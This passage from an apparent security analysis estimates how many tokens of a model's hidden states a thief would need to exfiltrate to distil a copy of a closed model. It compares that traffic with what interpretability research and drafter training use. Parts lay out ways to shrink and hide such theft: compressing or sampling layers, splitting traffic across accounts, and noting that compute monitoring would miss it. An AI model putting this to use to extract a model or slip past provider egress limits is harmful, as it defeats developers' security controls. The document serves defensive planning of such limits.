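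Each student started with all the teacher's weights that had a counterpart in the new design, including most of those in attention. The first 100 million tokens trained the new attention parts to reproduce the outputs of the old ones. The next 250 to 700 million trained the whole model to match the teacher's logits, and some versions then trained on another 100 million tokens of longer texts without the teacher. The best 7-billion-parameter student scored 68.2 on MMLU, compared with its teacher's 71.7. The 72-billion-parameter student was further behind its teacher, with 77.5 against 83.4.

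Goldstein and colleagues compared their method with seven others. The last column of the table gives the student's MMLU score as a share of the teacher's, with the score expected from random guessing subtracted from both.

| Method | Tokens | Share of teacher's MMLU score above chance |
|---|---|---|
| LoLCATs | 40 million | Below chance |
| RADLADS | 350–700 million | 92% |
| ARWKV | 60 or 830 million | 80% |
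| MOHAWK | 3–5 billion | Below chance |
| Llamba | 8–12 billion | 84% |
| Mamba in the Llama | 20 billion | 52% |
| DiJiang | 40 billion | 72% |
| SUPRA | 100 billion | 22% |

The methods used different teachers and student designs, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But their token budgets differed by a factor of 2,500, and larger budgets did not tend to give better copies. For this task, the recipe and the design of the replacement mattered more than the number of tokens.

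Haller, Golde and Akbik (2025) made a better controlled comparison in *What Matters in Linearizing Language Models?* They applied one recipe to seven replacement designs and copied every teacher weight each design could use. Each run used 3 billion tokens, including 80 million for matching attention outputs and 160 million for matching hidden states. At 1.7 billion parameters, the best design kept 94.2% of the teacher's average score and the worst kept 70.9%. Extending the runs to 10 billion tokens didn't close the gap between designs, and the best ones largely stopped improving after 6 to 7 billion.

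A thief without the weights can't assume token budgets like these. Attention conversion starts with the teacher's feed-forward weights, which make up two thirds of the weights in a standard layer and a much larger share in a mixture of experts, and which probably store most of the model's facts. The new attention parts also start in a model that already uses the teacher's coordinates, so they only have to learn one missing step in an otherwise working computation.

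One result from RADLADS supports this explanation. When Goldstein and colleagues gave the attention parts fresh weights instead of copies, the student was consistently worse, but still surprisingly good. They take this as a sign that most of the knowledge is in the feed-forward networks. They report no run in which the feed-forward networks started with random weights, as they would for a thief starting from scratch. The closest experiment is NVIDIA's control with random weights, where the student did no better than guessing.

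### How much hidden states save

The controlled evidence suggests that *g* is between about 1 and 2. The low end comes from Guigon and colleagues, who used students without inherited weights and a well-tuned logit baseline. The high end comes from Low-Rank Clone, where matching activations at least halved the time to an early milestone. Matching activations takes extra computation, so it probably saved at least as large a share of tokens as of time. But the Low-Rank Clone student had inherited weights and was also given values from inside the layers.

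How much training a model saves by aligning its internal representations can depend heavily on what one measures and when. *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (October 2026) trained a 150-million-parameter model that can produce several tokens in one run, with and without a loss that aligns these representations. Without the loss, the model needed 1.7 to 2.7 times as many training steps to get the same number of tokens right per run. On the ordinary measure of how well a model predicts text, the factor was 1.7 to 1.9 during the main phase of training, but only about 1.1 after the final phase, in which each update to the model is smaller.

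This model works differently from an ordinary student, so the exact figures may not carry over. But the result is a reason to be wary of large savings measured partway through a run, because an aligned student may learn quickly at first and then lose much of its lead. A thief who wants a competitive product cares about how well the student performs at the end of training.

A range of 1 to 2 is therefore a judgment, and *g* could turn out to be larger for several reasons:

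- **More layers.** The experiment closest to the thief's position used one layer. If training every layer separately worked from random weights, the saving could be far greater than a factor of 2.
- **A matching student.** A student with the same depth and width as the teacher could follow its computation directly. The experiments with random weights used much smaller students.
- **Better ways of comparing hidden states.** Bhattarai, Amjad and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Through Geometry-Aware Representational Alignment*, prove that the usual penalty can fall to zero even though the student arranges its features differently from the teacher. Penalties that preserve the arrangement improved results by up to 2 percentage points.
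- **A hard target.** On competition mathematics, students without hidden states stopped improving before they reached the teacher. If that also happens with full logits and unrelated models, *g* would be very large for the last few points of performance.

Guigon and colleagues think a breakthrough may be needed before hidden states play a significant role in general training. The results from late 2026 are not that breakthrough, but they make a value somewhat above 1 more plausible. The value for full-depth capture is still unknown.

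Even if *g* is near 1, a thief could record hidden states for only a small part of the token budget. Haller and colleagues matched attention outputs and hidden states on 8% of their tokens and used logits for the rest. Guigon and colleagues' two-stage method used hidden states for at most roughly a tenth of the tokens.

### Token budgets for the three aims

The budgets below are estimates that combine these results with assumptions about the thief, not measurements of theft. The low figures assume that hidden states halve the number of tokens needed (*g* = 2) where a published logit or text budget exists, and the high figures assume that they save no tokens (*g* = 1). The middle figures are the rounded geometric means of the low and high figures.

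The low figure for one skill is half of the 0.6 billion tokens used to transfer mathematical ability. The high figure assumes that a broad skill, such as software engineering, takes as many tokens as the general distillation in *PA1-OPD*. Both figures assume the thief starts with a capable open model.

For a strong general student, the low figure is half the budget in *PA1-OPD*. It assumes that the thief has an open model already close to the teacher, and that a large student needs no more tokens than a small one. Busbridge and colleagues' results make the second assumption doubtful. The high figure is for a 100-billion-parameter student that starts from random weights and is trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

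The figures for a near-exact copy are the least certain, because no experiment has produced one of a large model from activations alone. The low figure of 10 billion tokens is a few thousand times the theoretical minimum for the largest open models. It rests on the assumption that matching every layer can make up for not having the weights. The high figure comes from applying the rule of 20 tokens per parameter to a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It is close to the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used, so copying the model would save little or no data. Even that many tokens wouldn't guarantee a near-exact copy.

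| Aim | Low | Middle | High | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One valuable skill | 0.3 billion | 2 billion | 10 billion | Open model as starting point; measured budgets come from small models |
| Strong general student | 5 billion | 100 billion | 2 trillion | Low: open model close to the teacher. High: 100 billion parameters, random weights |
| Near-exact copy | 10 billion | 500 billion | 30 trillion | Low: layer-by-layer training works without inherited weights. High: as much data as the original model |

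## How much traffic the hidden states would make

The size of one token's hidden states depends on three numbers:

bytes per token = layers captured × *d* × bytes per number

Models usually hold hidden states in a 16-bit format, which takes two bytes per number. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, so the hidden states from all its layers take up 4.13 megabytes (MB) per token. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers and a width of 7,168, so its hidden states take up 0.87 MB per token. A token of English text takes about 4 bytes, so the hidden states are about a million times larger than the text for Llama and about 220,000 times larger for DeepSeek-V3.

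Kimi K3's hidden states come to 1.33 MB per token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the same depth and width as V3, but it passes four vectors between layers, and exporting all four would produce 3.5 MB per token.

These figures are calculated from published model dimensions, but engineers already store and move hidden states in bulk for speculative decoding. In this technique, a small model called a drafter guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Many recent drafters read the large model's hidden states, so their developers have to collect these for training. In *SpecZip*, Kim, Kil and colleagues (2026) recorded hidden states from five layers of the small model Qwen3-4B, at 25,600 bytes per token. A standard corpus of 1.35 million prompts, or more than a billion tokens, then takes up 34 terabytes (TB, a trillion bytes each), too much for the local disks of a typical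 eight-GPU machine.

Moving hidden states within a data center is much easier than getting them out, which a thief would have to do. *Parallel-Parallel Speculative Decoding* (2026) describes sending hidden states from five layers of width 4,096 from one GPU to another, at 655 kilobytes (KB) for 16 tokens, and calls the overhead negligible.

### Why a few entries are enough for logits but not for hidden states

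*Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) estimates that storing all of Llama 3's output probabilities for a trillion tokens would take 128 petabytes (PB, a thousand terabytes each). Storing the hidden states from every layer of the 405B model for the same tokens would take about 32 times as much.

In practice, trainers keep only a few logits. They usually store the 128 highest, which takes 768 bytes per token, with two bytes for each logit and four for its token ID. *Rethinking Selective Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes a more compact method, which samples 64 tokens from the teacher's probabilities at each position and stores each in three bytes. That takes 192 bytes per token, or 19.2 TB for 100 billion tokens.

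This works because each logit belongs to one possible next token, and a few tokens usually have nearly all the probability. The trainer can drop the other logits with only a modest loss in quality. In *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama student on an 8-billion-parameter teacher. The student reached a perplexity of 12.15 when trained on the teacher's 256 highest logits, compared with 11.66 when trained on all of them.

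The entries of a hidden state, by contrast, are coordinates of a vector, and a model can spread one piece of information over many coordinates and use one coordinate for many pieces. A small value in one place may matter as much as a large value in another, so keeping only the 128 largest entries would damage the vector in unpredictable ways. Guigon and colleagues say they had to store whole vectors for this reason. At two bytes per number, the one layer they kept takes about 770 TB over their dataset of roughly 150 billion tokens, while all 34 layers would have taken 26 PB.

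The final hidden state is a special case because multiplying it by the matrix *W* gives every logit. For Llama 3.1 405B, it takes 33 KB, about an eighth of the size of the logits. Khanbayov and Kurban point out that at least *d* + 1 logits are needed to work out all the others, so the final hidden state is the smallest exact record of the teacher's output. For the 405B model, *d* + 1 logits would take 98 KB, three times as much as the hidden state. They add that DeepSeek distilled V4 by storing final hidden states and rebuilding the logits during training.

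A thief who takes only the last layer's hidden states would need to rebuild the logits from them and train the student on those. When Khanbayov and Kurban trained five students to match the final hidden state directly, all five failed, with perplexities from 685 to 244,352. Students trained on the rebuilt logits scored between 12 and 19.

| What leaves the provider, per token | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
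|---|---|---|
| Text | 4 bytes | 4 bytes |
| 64 sampled logits | 192 bytes | 192 bytes |
| Top 128 logits | 768 bytes | 768 bytes |
| Final hidden state | 33 KB | 14 KB |
| All logits | about 260 KB | about 260 KB |
| Hidden states of every layer | 4.13 MB | 0.87 MB |

### The recording soon outgrows the model

At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes (GB). Its hidden states across all layers take up 4.13 MB per token, so recording them for about 196,000 tokens, the length of a long novel, would produce as much data as the model's weights.

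In theory, the thief needs at least one recorded number per weight, which takes 12*d* tokens for a dense model and 1.5 million tokens for DeepSeek-V3. At that minimum, the recording is the same size as the weights if both are stored at the same precision.

The recorded hidden states match the weights in size after fewer tokens if the provider stores the weights at lower precision than the hidden states. For Kimi K3, whose 4-bit weights take 1.4 TB, this happens after about a million tokens. The number is similar for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which keeps most of its weights in a 4-bit format.

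All the token budgets for a useful copy are far above these figures. The lowest, 300 million tokens for one skill, would produce a recording about 1,500 times the size of the 405B model's weights. An egress limit strict enough to protect the weights would therefore stop full-depth capture almost at once.

### Totals and transfer times

The table multiplies the bytes per token by a range of token budgets. The transfer times assume a steady 10 gigabits per second, or 1.25 GB per second. The 100-million and 700-million rows come from the RADLADS attention conversions, whose students inherited most of their weights from the teacher. The other rows use the estimated token budgets for a thief.

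| Tokens | Where the budget comes from | Llama 3.1 405B | Time | DeepSeek-V3 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | RADLADS, first stage | 413 TB | 3.8 days | 87 TB | 19 hours |
| 300 million | One skill, low | 1.2 PB | 11 days | 262 TB | 2.4 days |
| 700 million | RADLADS, longest main stage | 2.9 PB | 27 days | 612 TB | 5.7 days |
| 2 billion | One skill, middle | 8.3 PB | 76 days | 1.7 PB | 16 days |
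| 10 billion | One skill, high; near-exact copy, low | 41 PB | 1 year | 8.7 PB | 81 days |
| 100 billion | General student, middle | 413 PB | 10 years | 87 PB | 2.2 years |
| 500 billion | Near-exact copy, middle | 2,060 PB | 52 years | 437 PB | 11 years |

As text, 10 billion tokens take 40 GB and cross the same connection in about half a minute.

These times depend on the assumed connection. At 100 gigabits per second, transferring the hidden states for the 10 billion tokens from the 405B model would take 38 days instead of a year, and a thief could split the traffic among several accounts. The thief may not need to store all the data, since a student can train on hidden states as they arrive, but each later pass over the same text would then require sending them again.

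Recording hidden states for only 8% of the tokens, the share Haller and colleagues used, would reduce the total for 10 billion tokens from the 405B model to 3.3 PB, which would take about a month to transfer.

Recording more than the hidden states would greatly increase the traffic. Low-Rank Clone, the method of Hao and colleagues, matches seven vectors in every layer: attention's queries, keys and values, two vectors inside the feed-forward network, and the outputs of attention and the feed-forward network. In the 405B model, these add up to 157,696 numbers per layer, compared with 16,384 for the hidden state. For 10 billion tokens, the total would be 397 PB, nearly ten times as much as for the hidden states alone.

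Two thirds of that comes from the two feed-forward vectors, which have 53,248 numbers each. One of them, the gate, is Low-Rank Clone's most useful signal and is more than three times the size of the hidden state.

### How far a thief could shrink the recording

A thief can reduce the traffic by taking hidden states from fewer layers, using fewer bits per number or keeping fewer dimensions of each vector. The table shows the effect on traffic for 10 billion tokens from the 405B model. The figures for 16-fold and 64-fold compression are right only if rates measured on much smaller recordings hold at this scale.

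| What the thief records | Bytes per token | Total | Time at 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 126 layers, 16 bits | 4.13 MB | 41 PB | 1 year |
| All 126 layers, 8 bits | 2.06 MB | 21 PB | 191 days |
| All 126 layers, compressed 16-fold | 258 KB | 2.6 PB | 24 days |
| All 126 layers, compressed 64-fold | 65 KB | 645 TB | 6 days |
| Five layers, 16 bits | 164 KB | 1.6 PB | 15 days |
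| One layer, 16 bits | 33 KB | 328 TB | 3 days |
| One layer, compressed 16-fold | 2 KB | 20 TB | 4.6 hours |
| One layer, compressed 64-fold | 512 bytes | 5.1 TB | 68 minutes |

**Fewer layers.** The simplest way to reduce the traffic is to record one layer instead of 126. But in Guigon and colleagues' experiment, using one middle layer along with the logits worked hardly any better than using the logits alone, and the thief could no longer train each layer separately. Recording every fourth layer cuts the traffic to a quarter, but the thief then has to train the layers in blocks of four.

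Matching every layer is at least practical on a small scale. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues matched all 28 layers of a teacher with a width of 1,536. At two bytes per number, those hidden states come to 86 KB per token, about a fiftieth of the figure for the 405B model.

The best measurements of how much is lost by storing hidden states in fewer bits come from drafters, small models that propose tokens for a large model to check. Kim and colleagues trained drafters on compressed hidden states and counted how many tokens the large model accepted per check. Drafters trained on 8-bit states did as well as those trained on 16-bit states, and drafters trained on 4-bit states had 99.75% as many tokens accepted.

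Compression could do much more harm to a near-exact copy, which depends on the differences between neighboring hidden states. A common 8-bit floating-point format rounds each number by up to about 6%, which can completely hide a 5% change. A thief who can run code beside the model could avoid this by computing the differences first and then compressing them.

Hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, so they can be compressed by storing fewer dimensions. Kim and colleagues found that 99% of the variance in their recordings lay in 32% of the directions. Their method finds the directions with the most variance, gives more bits to those that vary more, and drops the rest. At 16-fold compression, it keeps 42% of the directions.

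| Compression | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-122B, a mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 16-fold | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| 32-fold | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| 64-fold | 96.5% | 97.4% |

The percentages give the accepted length relative to that of a drafter trained on the uncompressed recording. The result depends heavily on the compression method. One that spread its bits evenly over all directions kept only 61% of the accepted length for Qwen3-4B at 64-fold compression. In a longer run with the full 1.35 million prompts, 16-fold compression caused no measurable loss.

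Drafters are an easy test, though, because a drafter receives the large model's real hidden states whenever it runs, and the large model corrects its mistakes. A student trained on stolen hidden states has to run without the large model's help.

Kim and colleagues attribute much of the loss to training drafters on compressed vectors and then giving them exact ones in use. A thief's student model would avoid this problem if it only tried to match the vectors, because it would never receive them as input.

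But errors can still build up in a student made by training each layer separately. The closest case among the drafters is EAGLE-3, which feeds its own predicted hidden state back into itself. It kept only 96.8% of its accepted length at 16-fold compression and 92.4% at 32-fold. When Kim and colleagues removed the rounding errors but still left out the same directions, the accepted length recovered completely. This suggests that missing directions would harm a layer-by-layer copy less than coarse rounding would, though nobody appears to have tested it.

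A thief can also run long texts through the model but record hidden states only for the tokens where they help most. *Rethinking Selective Knowledge Distillation* tested this selection with logits rather than hidden states, using Qwen3-8B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B as the student. Training on the 20% of tokens where the student was least certain gave an average accuracy of 64.8%, slightly better than the 64.4% from training on all of them. On a set of mathematics problems, the same selection scored 69.5%, compared with 71.6% for training on all tokens.

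The thief could choose the tokens on their own computers, since the choice depends only on the student. If the method worked as well for hidden states, it would cut the traffic by another factor of five. Combined with 16-fold compression, 10 billion tokens of text would then require about 520 TB of hidden states from all 126 layers of the 405B model, which would take five days to transfer.

The smallest plausible theft would copy one layer compressed 64-fold, which takes 512 bytes per token, less than a record of the top 128 logits. For the lowest budget, 300 million tokens, the total is 154 GB. That is less than a fifth of the size of the weights and could be transferred out in about two minutes. There is no evidence that a single layer this heavily compressed would help a student, but a provider can't assume that every theft of hidden states would involve petabytes.

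These savings depend on compressing the data before it leaves. Compression adds little GPU time. In Kim and colleagues' system, running Qwen3-4B while recording and compressing its hidden states took 28.9 microseconds of GPU time per token, almost the same as running the model alone. But a thief who can't run code beside the model and can only retrieve whole 16-bit vectors has to move the full volume for every layer they request.

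### The provider's computing bill would look ordinary

A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token. For 10 billion tokens through a 405-billion-parameter model, that is

2 × 405 billion × 10 billion ≈ 8 × 10²¹ operations

If each GPU sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, the job takes about 5,600 GPU-hours, or two weeks on 16 GPUs. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, it costs about $17,000. Scaling up Kim and colleagues' measured time for Qwen3-4B in proportion to model size gives a similar estimate, about 8,000 GPU-hours.

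Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, nearly 5,000 times as many as the thief's job would take. A provider that serves millions of customers would hardly notice the job in its total computing load, and the same amount of computing would be a reasonable allowance for a research team. Mixture-of-experts models take less computation to run. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, so the same 10 billion tokens would take about 500 GPU-hours.

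At the high estimate, a near-exact copy would need 30 trillion tokens. Running them through the 405B model would take about 17 million GPU-hours, which no provider would overlook.

Network bandwidth limits full-depth capture much more than computing does. At the assumed speed, each GPU running the 405B model accounts for about 490 tokens per second. The hidden states for those tokens come to 2 GB per second, more than a 10-gigabit connection can carry. For DeepSeek-V3, each GPU's share would fill almost four such connections. A provider that monitors only GPU use could therefore miss a theft that is obvious from its network traffic.

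### What a twofold saving in tokens would cost

The controlled experiments suggest that adding hidden states cuts the token budget by at most about half. Suppose a student needs 20 billion tokens without hidden states and 10 billion with them. The 20 billion tokens take 80 GB as text. With full-depth capture, the 10 billion tokens take 41 PB for the 405B model, about 500,000 times as much as the text, and 8.7 PB for DeepSeek-V3, about 110,000 times as much.

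The gap is smaller, but still large, when the alternative is logits.

| Teacher: Llama 3.1 405B | Tokens | Traffic | Full-depth capture is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 20 billion | 80 GB | 500,000 times |
| Top 128 logits | 20 billion | 15 TB | 2,700 times |
| Final hidden state, giving all logits | 20 billion | 655 TB | 63 times |
| Hidden states of every layer | 10 billion | 41 PB | – |

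Hidden states would have to cut the number of tokens needed by a factor of about a million to create no more traffic than text. They would be worth taking if the thief is short of tokens but has bandwidth to spare, for instance because the provider limits tokens but not bytes. They might also be worth taking if students trained on text or logits stop improving before they reach the teacher's level, as happened in one of Yang and colleagues' experiments on competition mathematics. Otherwise, the thief would do better to take twice as many tokens of text or logits.

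## How much activation data interpretability research uses

Whether a cap on volume could work depends on how much data honest projects use, and that varies enormously. Testing whether a model represents a single fact may require a few gigabytes of hidden states, while cataloging everything the model represents may require petabytes.

The token counts below come from published papers unless marked as assumptions. The sizes for Llama 3.1 405B are calculated assuming 16-bit numbers. A token's hidden state takes 33 KB at one layer, and its hidden states across all layers take 4.13 MB.

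### Patching, circuit tracing and steering

Researchers use activation patching to find which hidden states affect a model's answer, by swapping hidden states between two runs. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". The researcher runs the first prompt again but replaces the hidden state for the last token of "Eiffel Tower" at one layer with the one for the last token of "Colosseum". If the answer changes to "Rome", that hidden state carried the information about the city.

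Researchers usually repeat this for every layer and position. A ten-token prompt in a 126-layer model requires 1,260 runs, but each run yields a single number, such as the change in the score for "Rome". Exporting every hidden state for both prompts would produce 83 MB of data, and 1,000 such pairs would produce 83 GB.

Circuit tracing maps the steps that lead to one answer. It often relies on transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate the model's feed-forward networks using features people can interpret. The method draws a graph of the features active on a prompt, then removes those that matter little for a chosen token (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*). One comparison in the paper uses a single unfinished prompt, "The National Data Authority (N". Tracing a prompt this short takes about as little data as patching it, but training the transcoders first takes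 far more.

Steering changes a model's behavior by adding a vector to its hidden states while it writes. To make a model more formal, a researcher might average the hidden states for 500 formal texts and subtract the average for 500 casual ones. With one position and one layer per text, those 1,000 hidden states take up 33 MB. After that, the researcher sends in a vector and gets text back, using some trial and error to find the right strength. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier project that tuned the strength over about 100 runs. The text from that many runs would be very little data.

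### Linear probes

A linear probe tests whether hidden states contain a particular piece of information, such as whether a statement is true. It multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*_d*h*_d + *b*

A researcher trains a probe's weights on labeled examples, then checks its scores on new ones. A probe for Llama 3.1 405B has only 16,385 parameters, so it needs little data compared with a language model.

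A probe trained on 20,000 prompts, using the last token of each and three layers, needs

20,000 × 1 × 3 × 16,384 × 2 bytes ≈ 2 GB

The dataset is small mainly because the researcher records so few positions and layers. If the prompts averaged 200 tokens and the researcher exported every position at every layer, the total would be 16.5 TB, or 8,400 times as much.

Published data sets are similar in size. Karvonen and colleagues took 48,000 training texts from each of seven classification data sets. Storing activations from one layer at one token position in each of 48,000 texts would take 1.6 GB for the 405B model.

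*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used linear regression, which works like a probe but predicts quantities instead of categories. It took 300 texts of 1,024 tokens each and dropped the first 200 positions of each text, which left about 247,000 activations. It trained on 150,000 of them, at least 30 for each dimension of the models it studied. At that ratio, the much wider 405B model would need about 490,000 activations, or 16 GB.

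Linear probes remain useful despite more ambitious methods. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) took a model that answers questions about activations and trained it further on specific tasks, but it consistently failed to beat simple linear probes.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. For example, a researcher can give it hidden states recorded while the other model read a movie review and ask whether the review is positive. Oracles can also help audit models. In one test, Karvonen and colleagues' oracle had to name a secret word that a model had been trained to hint at but never say.

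The oracles' training set had about a million examples, or 65 million tokens, with hidden states taken from layers 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the model. Most examples used one layer and between one and 50 positions. Based on the ranges in the paper, that is about 11 million hidden states, not counting those from 32,000 examples that used every position in a passage. On the 405B model, 11 million hidden states take up 360 GB. Saving all three layers for 65 million tokens would take 6.4 TB.

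Karvonen and colleagues generated the activations during training, so they stored none of them. For the open models, each oracle was the model under study with a small set of trainable weights added. An outside researcher without access to the model's weights would have to start from a different model or ask the provider to do the training. The team also made an oracle for a closed model, Claude Haiku 3.5, but some team members worked at Anthropic. That oracle used a single middle layer.

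Newer oracles use more layers. Bauer and colleagues trained each of their oracles on 50 million tokens and got better results from five neighboring layers than from one, though they note that a single well-chosen layer gives most of the benefit. Activations from five layers for 50 million tokens would take up 8.2 TB for the 405B model.

Replacing ordinary web text with reasoning written by the model under study helped slightly. A thief who wants to copy a model's reasoning skill would request the same kind of text, so the provider may learn little about a request's purpose from its content.

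Future oracles could need much more data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that trains without prewritten questions and answers. One copy of Claude describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that description (Anthropic, *Natural language autoencoders*). A closer reconstruction indicates a better description. Any text can supply activations for this training, so it could in principle use as many tokens as dictionary training does.

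### Dictionary training

A probe looks for something the researcher already has in mind. Dictionary training tries to find all the features a model uses. A sparse autoencoder takes in a hidden state *h*, turns it into a long list of features, and rebuilds the hidden state from them:

features = σ(*W*_enc *h* + *b*_enc)

rebuilt *h* = *W*_dec × features + *b*_dec

Here σ is a function that sets most features to zero. Training penalizes both the error in the rebuilt hidden state and the number of active features. If the training works well, each feature responds to something recognizable, such as text about scams.

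Finding features takes a lot of data because many of them are rare. A feature that is active once in 10 million tokens appears only about 400 times in 4 billion tokens, and a sample the size of those used to train probes would probably miss it. Someone copying a model would have the same difficulty capturing its rare knowledge.

Small studies of training methods can use less data. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trained autoencoders on activations from one layer of Gemma 2 2B for about 50 million tokens, and used 500 million tokens to calculate statistics for rescaling the data. Activations from one layer of the 405B model would take up 1.6 TB for 50 million tokens and 16 TB for 500 million.

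Autoencoders meant for other researchers to use have had much larger budgets. For *Gemma Scope*, the standard reference, Google DeepMind used 4 billion tokens for each autoencoder with 16,384 features, 16 billion for those with about a million features, and 8 billion for the sizes in between. On the 405B model, one layer for 4 billion tokens takes

4 billion × 16,384 × 2 bytes ≈ 131 TB

and all 126 layers take 16.5 PB. That is the same as full-depth capture of 4 billion tokens, twice the middle estimate for stealing one skill.

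Even this figure is probably too low for a model of that size. A dictionary normally has many more features than the hidden state has dimensions, and 16,384 features would only equal the 405B model's width. With 8 billion tokens, the number used for most larger dictionaries, the data would take up 262 TB per layer, or 33 PB for all layers combined.

### Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes a first release of more than 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting versions with different numbers of active features. The release covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and three layers of the 27B model. The researchers trained the autoencoders on three kinds of activation in each layer: the attention output, the feed-forward output, and the hidden state after the layer.

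Gemma Scope saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 PB) of activations. The reported sizes are consistent with the models' dimensions. For example, Gemma 2 9B has a width of 3,584, and each number was stored in 32 bits, so the activations for 8 billion tokens at one place in one layer should take 115 TB. The paper reports about 100 tebibytes (110 TB).

Honest researchers have good reasons to keep so much data. Lieberum and colleagues wanted to retrain autoencoders with different settings, and estimated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs less than a tenth as much as generating them again. Training a single autoencoder for the 9B model also meant reading activations at more than 1 gibibyte per second, which would nearly fill a 10-gigabit connection. A provider that saw an outside researcher sustain that speed for days could be looking at ordinary autoencoder training.

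Google DeepMind's announcement of the second release, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), gives a total of about 110 PB, nearly five times as much. The suite covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and adds transcoders throughout. McDougall and colleagues say they largely kept the earlier training method. If they also kept 32-bit storage and saved four vectors per layer, 110 PB corresponds to roughly 11 billion tokens per model.

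No public suite appears to cover every layer of a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B. But the amount of data per token depends on a model's depth and width, not directly on its number of parameters. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and a width of 5,376, so capturing every layer produces 333,000 numbers per token. For DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, the figure is 437,000. A suite for a large mixture-of-experts model might therefore need only about 30% more data per token than one that already exists.

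Both Gemma Scope teams worked for the company that built the models, so they could collect petabytes of activations without sending any of them to outsiders. Their projects show how much data this research can use, but they are not a precedent for exporting that much from a closed model.

### Transcoders are partial copies

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input. It can reveal which features a layer contains but not how the model computes them. A transcoder takes the input to a feed-forward network and learns to predict that network's output, so it imitates part of the computation:

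error = |feed-forward output − transcoder output|²

Training a transcoder is very close to distillation, and Bercovich and colleagues trained Puzzle's replacement parts the same way. The main difference is that a transcoder must also keep most of its features inactive so that people can interpret it.

A complete set of transcoders therefore imitates every feed-forward network in the model, and these networks probably hold most of its facts. An honest team that trains such a set and keeps it has a partial copy of the model, even if it deletes all the recorded activations.

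The data is also sensitive because it lets a thief separate the effect of attention from that of the feed-forward network, which leaves two smaller problems to solve in each layer. An ordinary recording of the hidden states between layers doesn't allow this, because the input to the feed-forward network comes from the middle of the layer, after attention has made its change. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trained transcoders on 10 billion tokens, going through them four times. Storing two vectors per layer for 10 billion tokens would take 83 PB on the 405B model.

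The copy still lacks attention, the starting vectors for tokens and the final matrix *W*. Goldstein and colleagues had the teacher's exact feed-forward weights when they replaced attention. A thief would have to train attention around imperfect imitations of the feed-forward layers, and nobody appears to have published a test of that.

Transcoders would also be awkward to use as a product. The suite for Gemma 3 27B includes transcoders for every layer with about 262,000 features and 2.8 billion weights each. A set with one for every layer has 175 billion weights, more than six times as many as the model. Only 10 or 100 features are meant to be active for each token, which limits how closely a transcoder can match the original.

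Some transcoders may nonetheless reveal details of the original weights. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) concludes that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", meaning each corresponds to a single neuron in the original network. Where that is true, a thief could learn what those neurons respond to and what they add to the hidden state.

A newer type, the cross-layer transcoder, lets features from earlier layers help predict the outputs of later ones. Its number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers, and McDougall and colleagues trained full versions only for their two smallest models. Researchers also compress activation data. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports that storing it as 8-bit integers reduces storage by a factor of up to 3.6, with a reconstruction error of 12.5%.

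### Draft models for faster generation

Not all honest demand for hidden states comes from research. Companies also need them to train drafters for speculative decoding.

In the popular EAGLE-3 design, the drafter combines hidden states from an early, a middle and a late layer. *EAGLE-3* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained it on about 532,000 conversations from two public data sets. LMSYS's *SpecForge* (2025), which announced open-source software for training these drafters, estimates that storing the hidden states for the same two sources takes about 12 TB. For a smaller job on Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's *Train Eagle-3 Model Offline* gives 1.6 TB for 50,000 samples averaging 1,024 tokens, which matches four hidden states per token.

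Larger data sets produce better drafters. In *SpecForge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) increased the training data for a Llama 3.1 8B drafter from 320,000 to 1.4 million conversations, which raised the average number of tokens accepted per check on a mathematics test from 2.82 to 3.48. They have also released drafters for models as large as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3. SGLang's guide *Eagle3 for Llama3* advises against storing hidden states for data sets of this size because they take up so much disk space.

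The alternative is to send the hidden states straight to the machines that train the drafter. PyTorch's *TorchSpec* describes doing this for Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, using 600,000 training samples (6 billion tokens) and hidden states from four layers. At a width of 7,168, the hidden states total 344 TB, none of which the team had to save to disk. *AngelSpec* (2026) uses the same technique. A provider therefore can't assume that a large transfer of hidden states will leave a large file behind.

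A team that streams hidden states instead of storing them has to send them again for each pass over the training data. Kim and colleagues trained their full-size drafters for ten passes, so streaming would multiply the traffic by ten.

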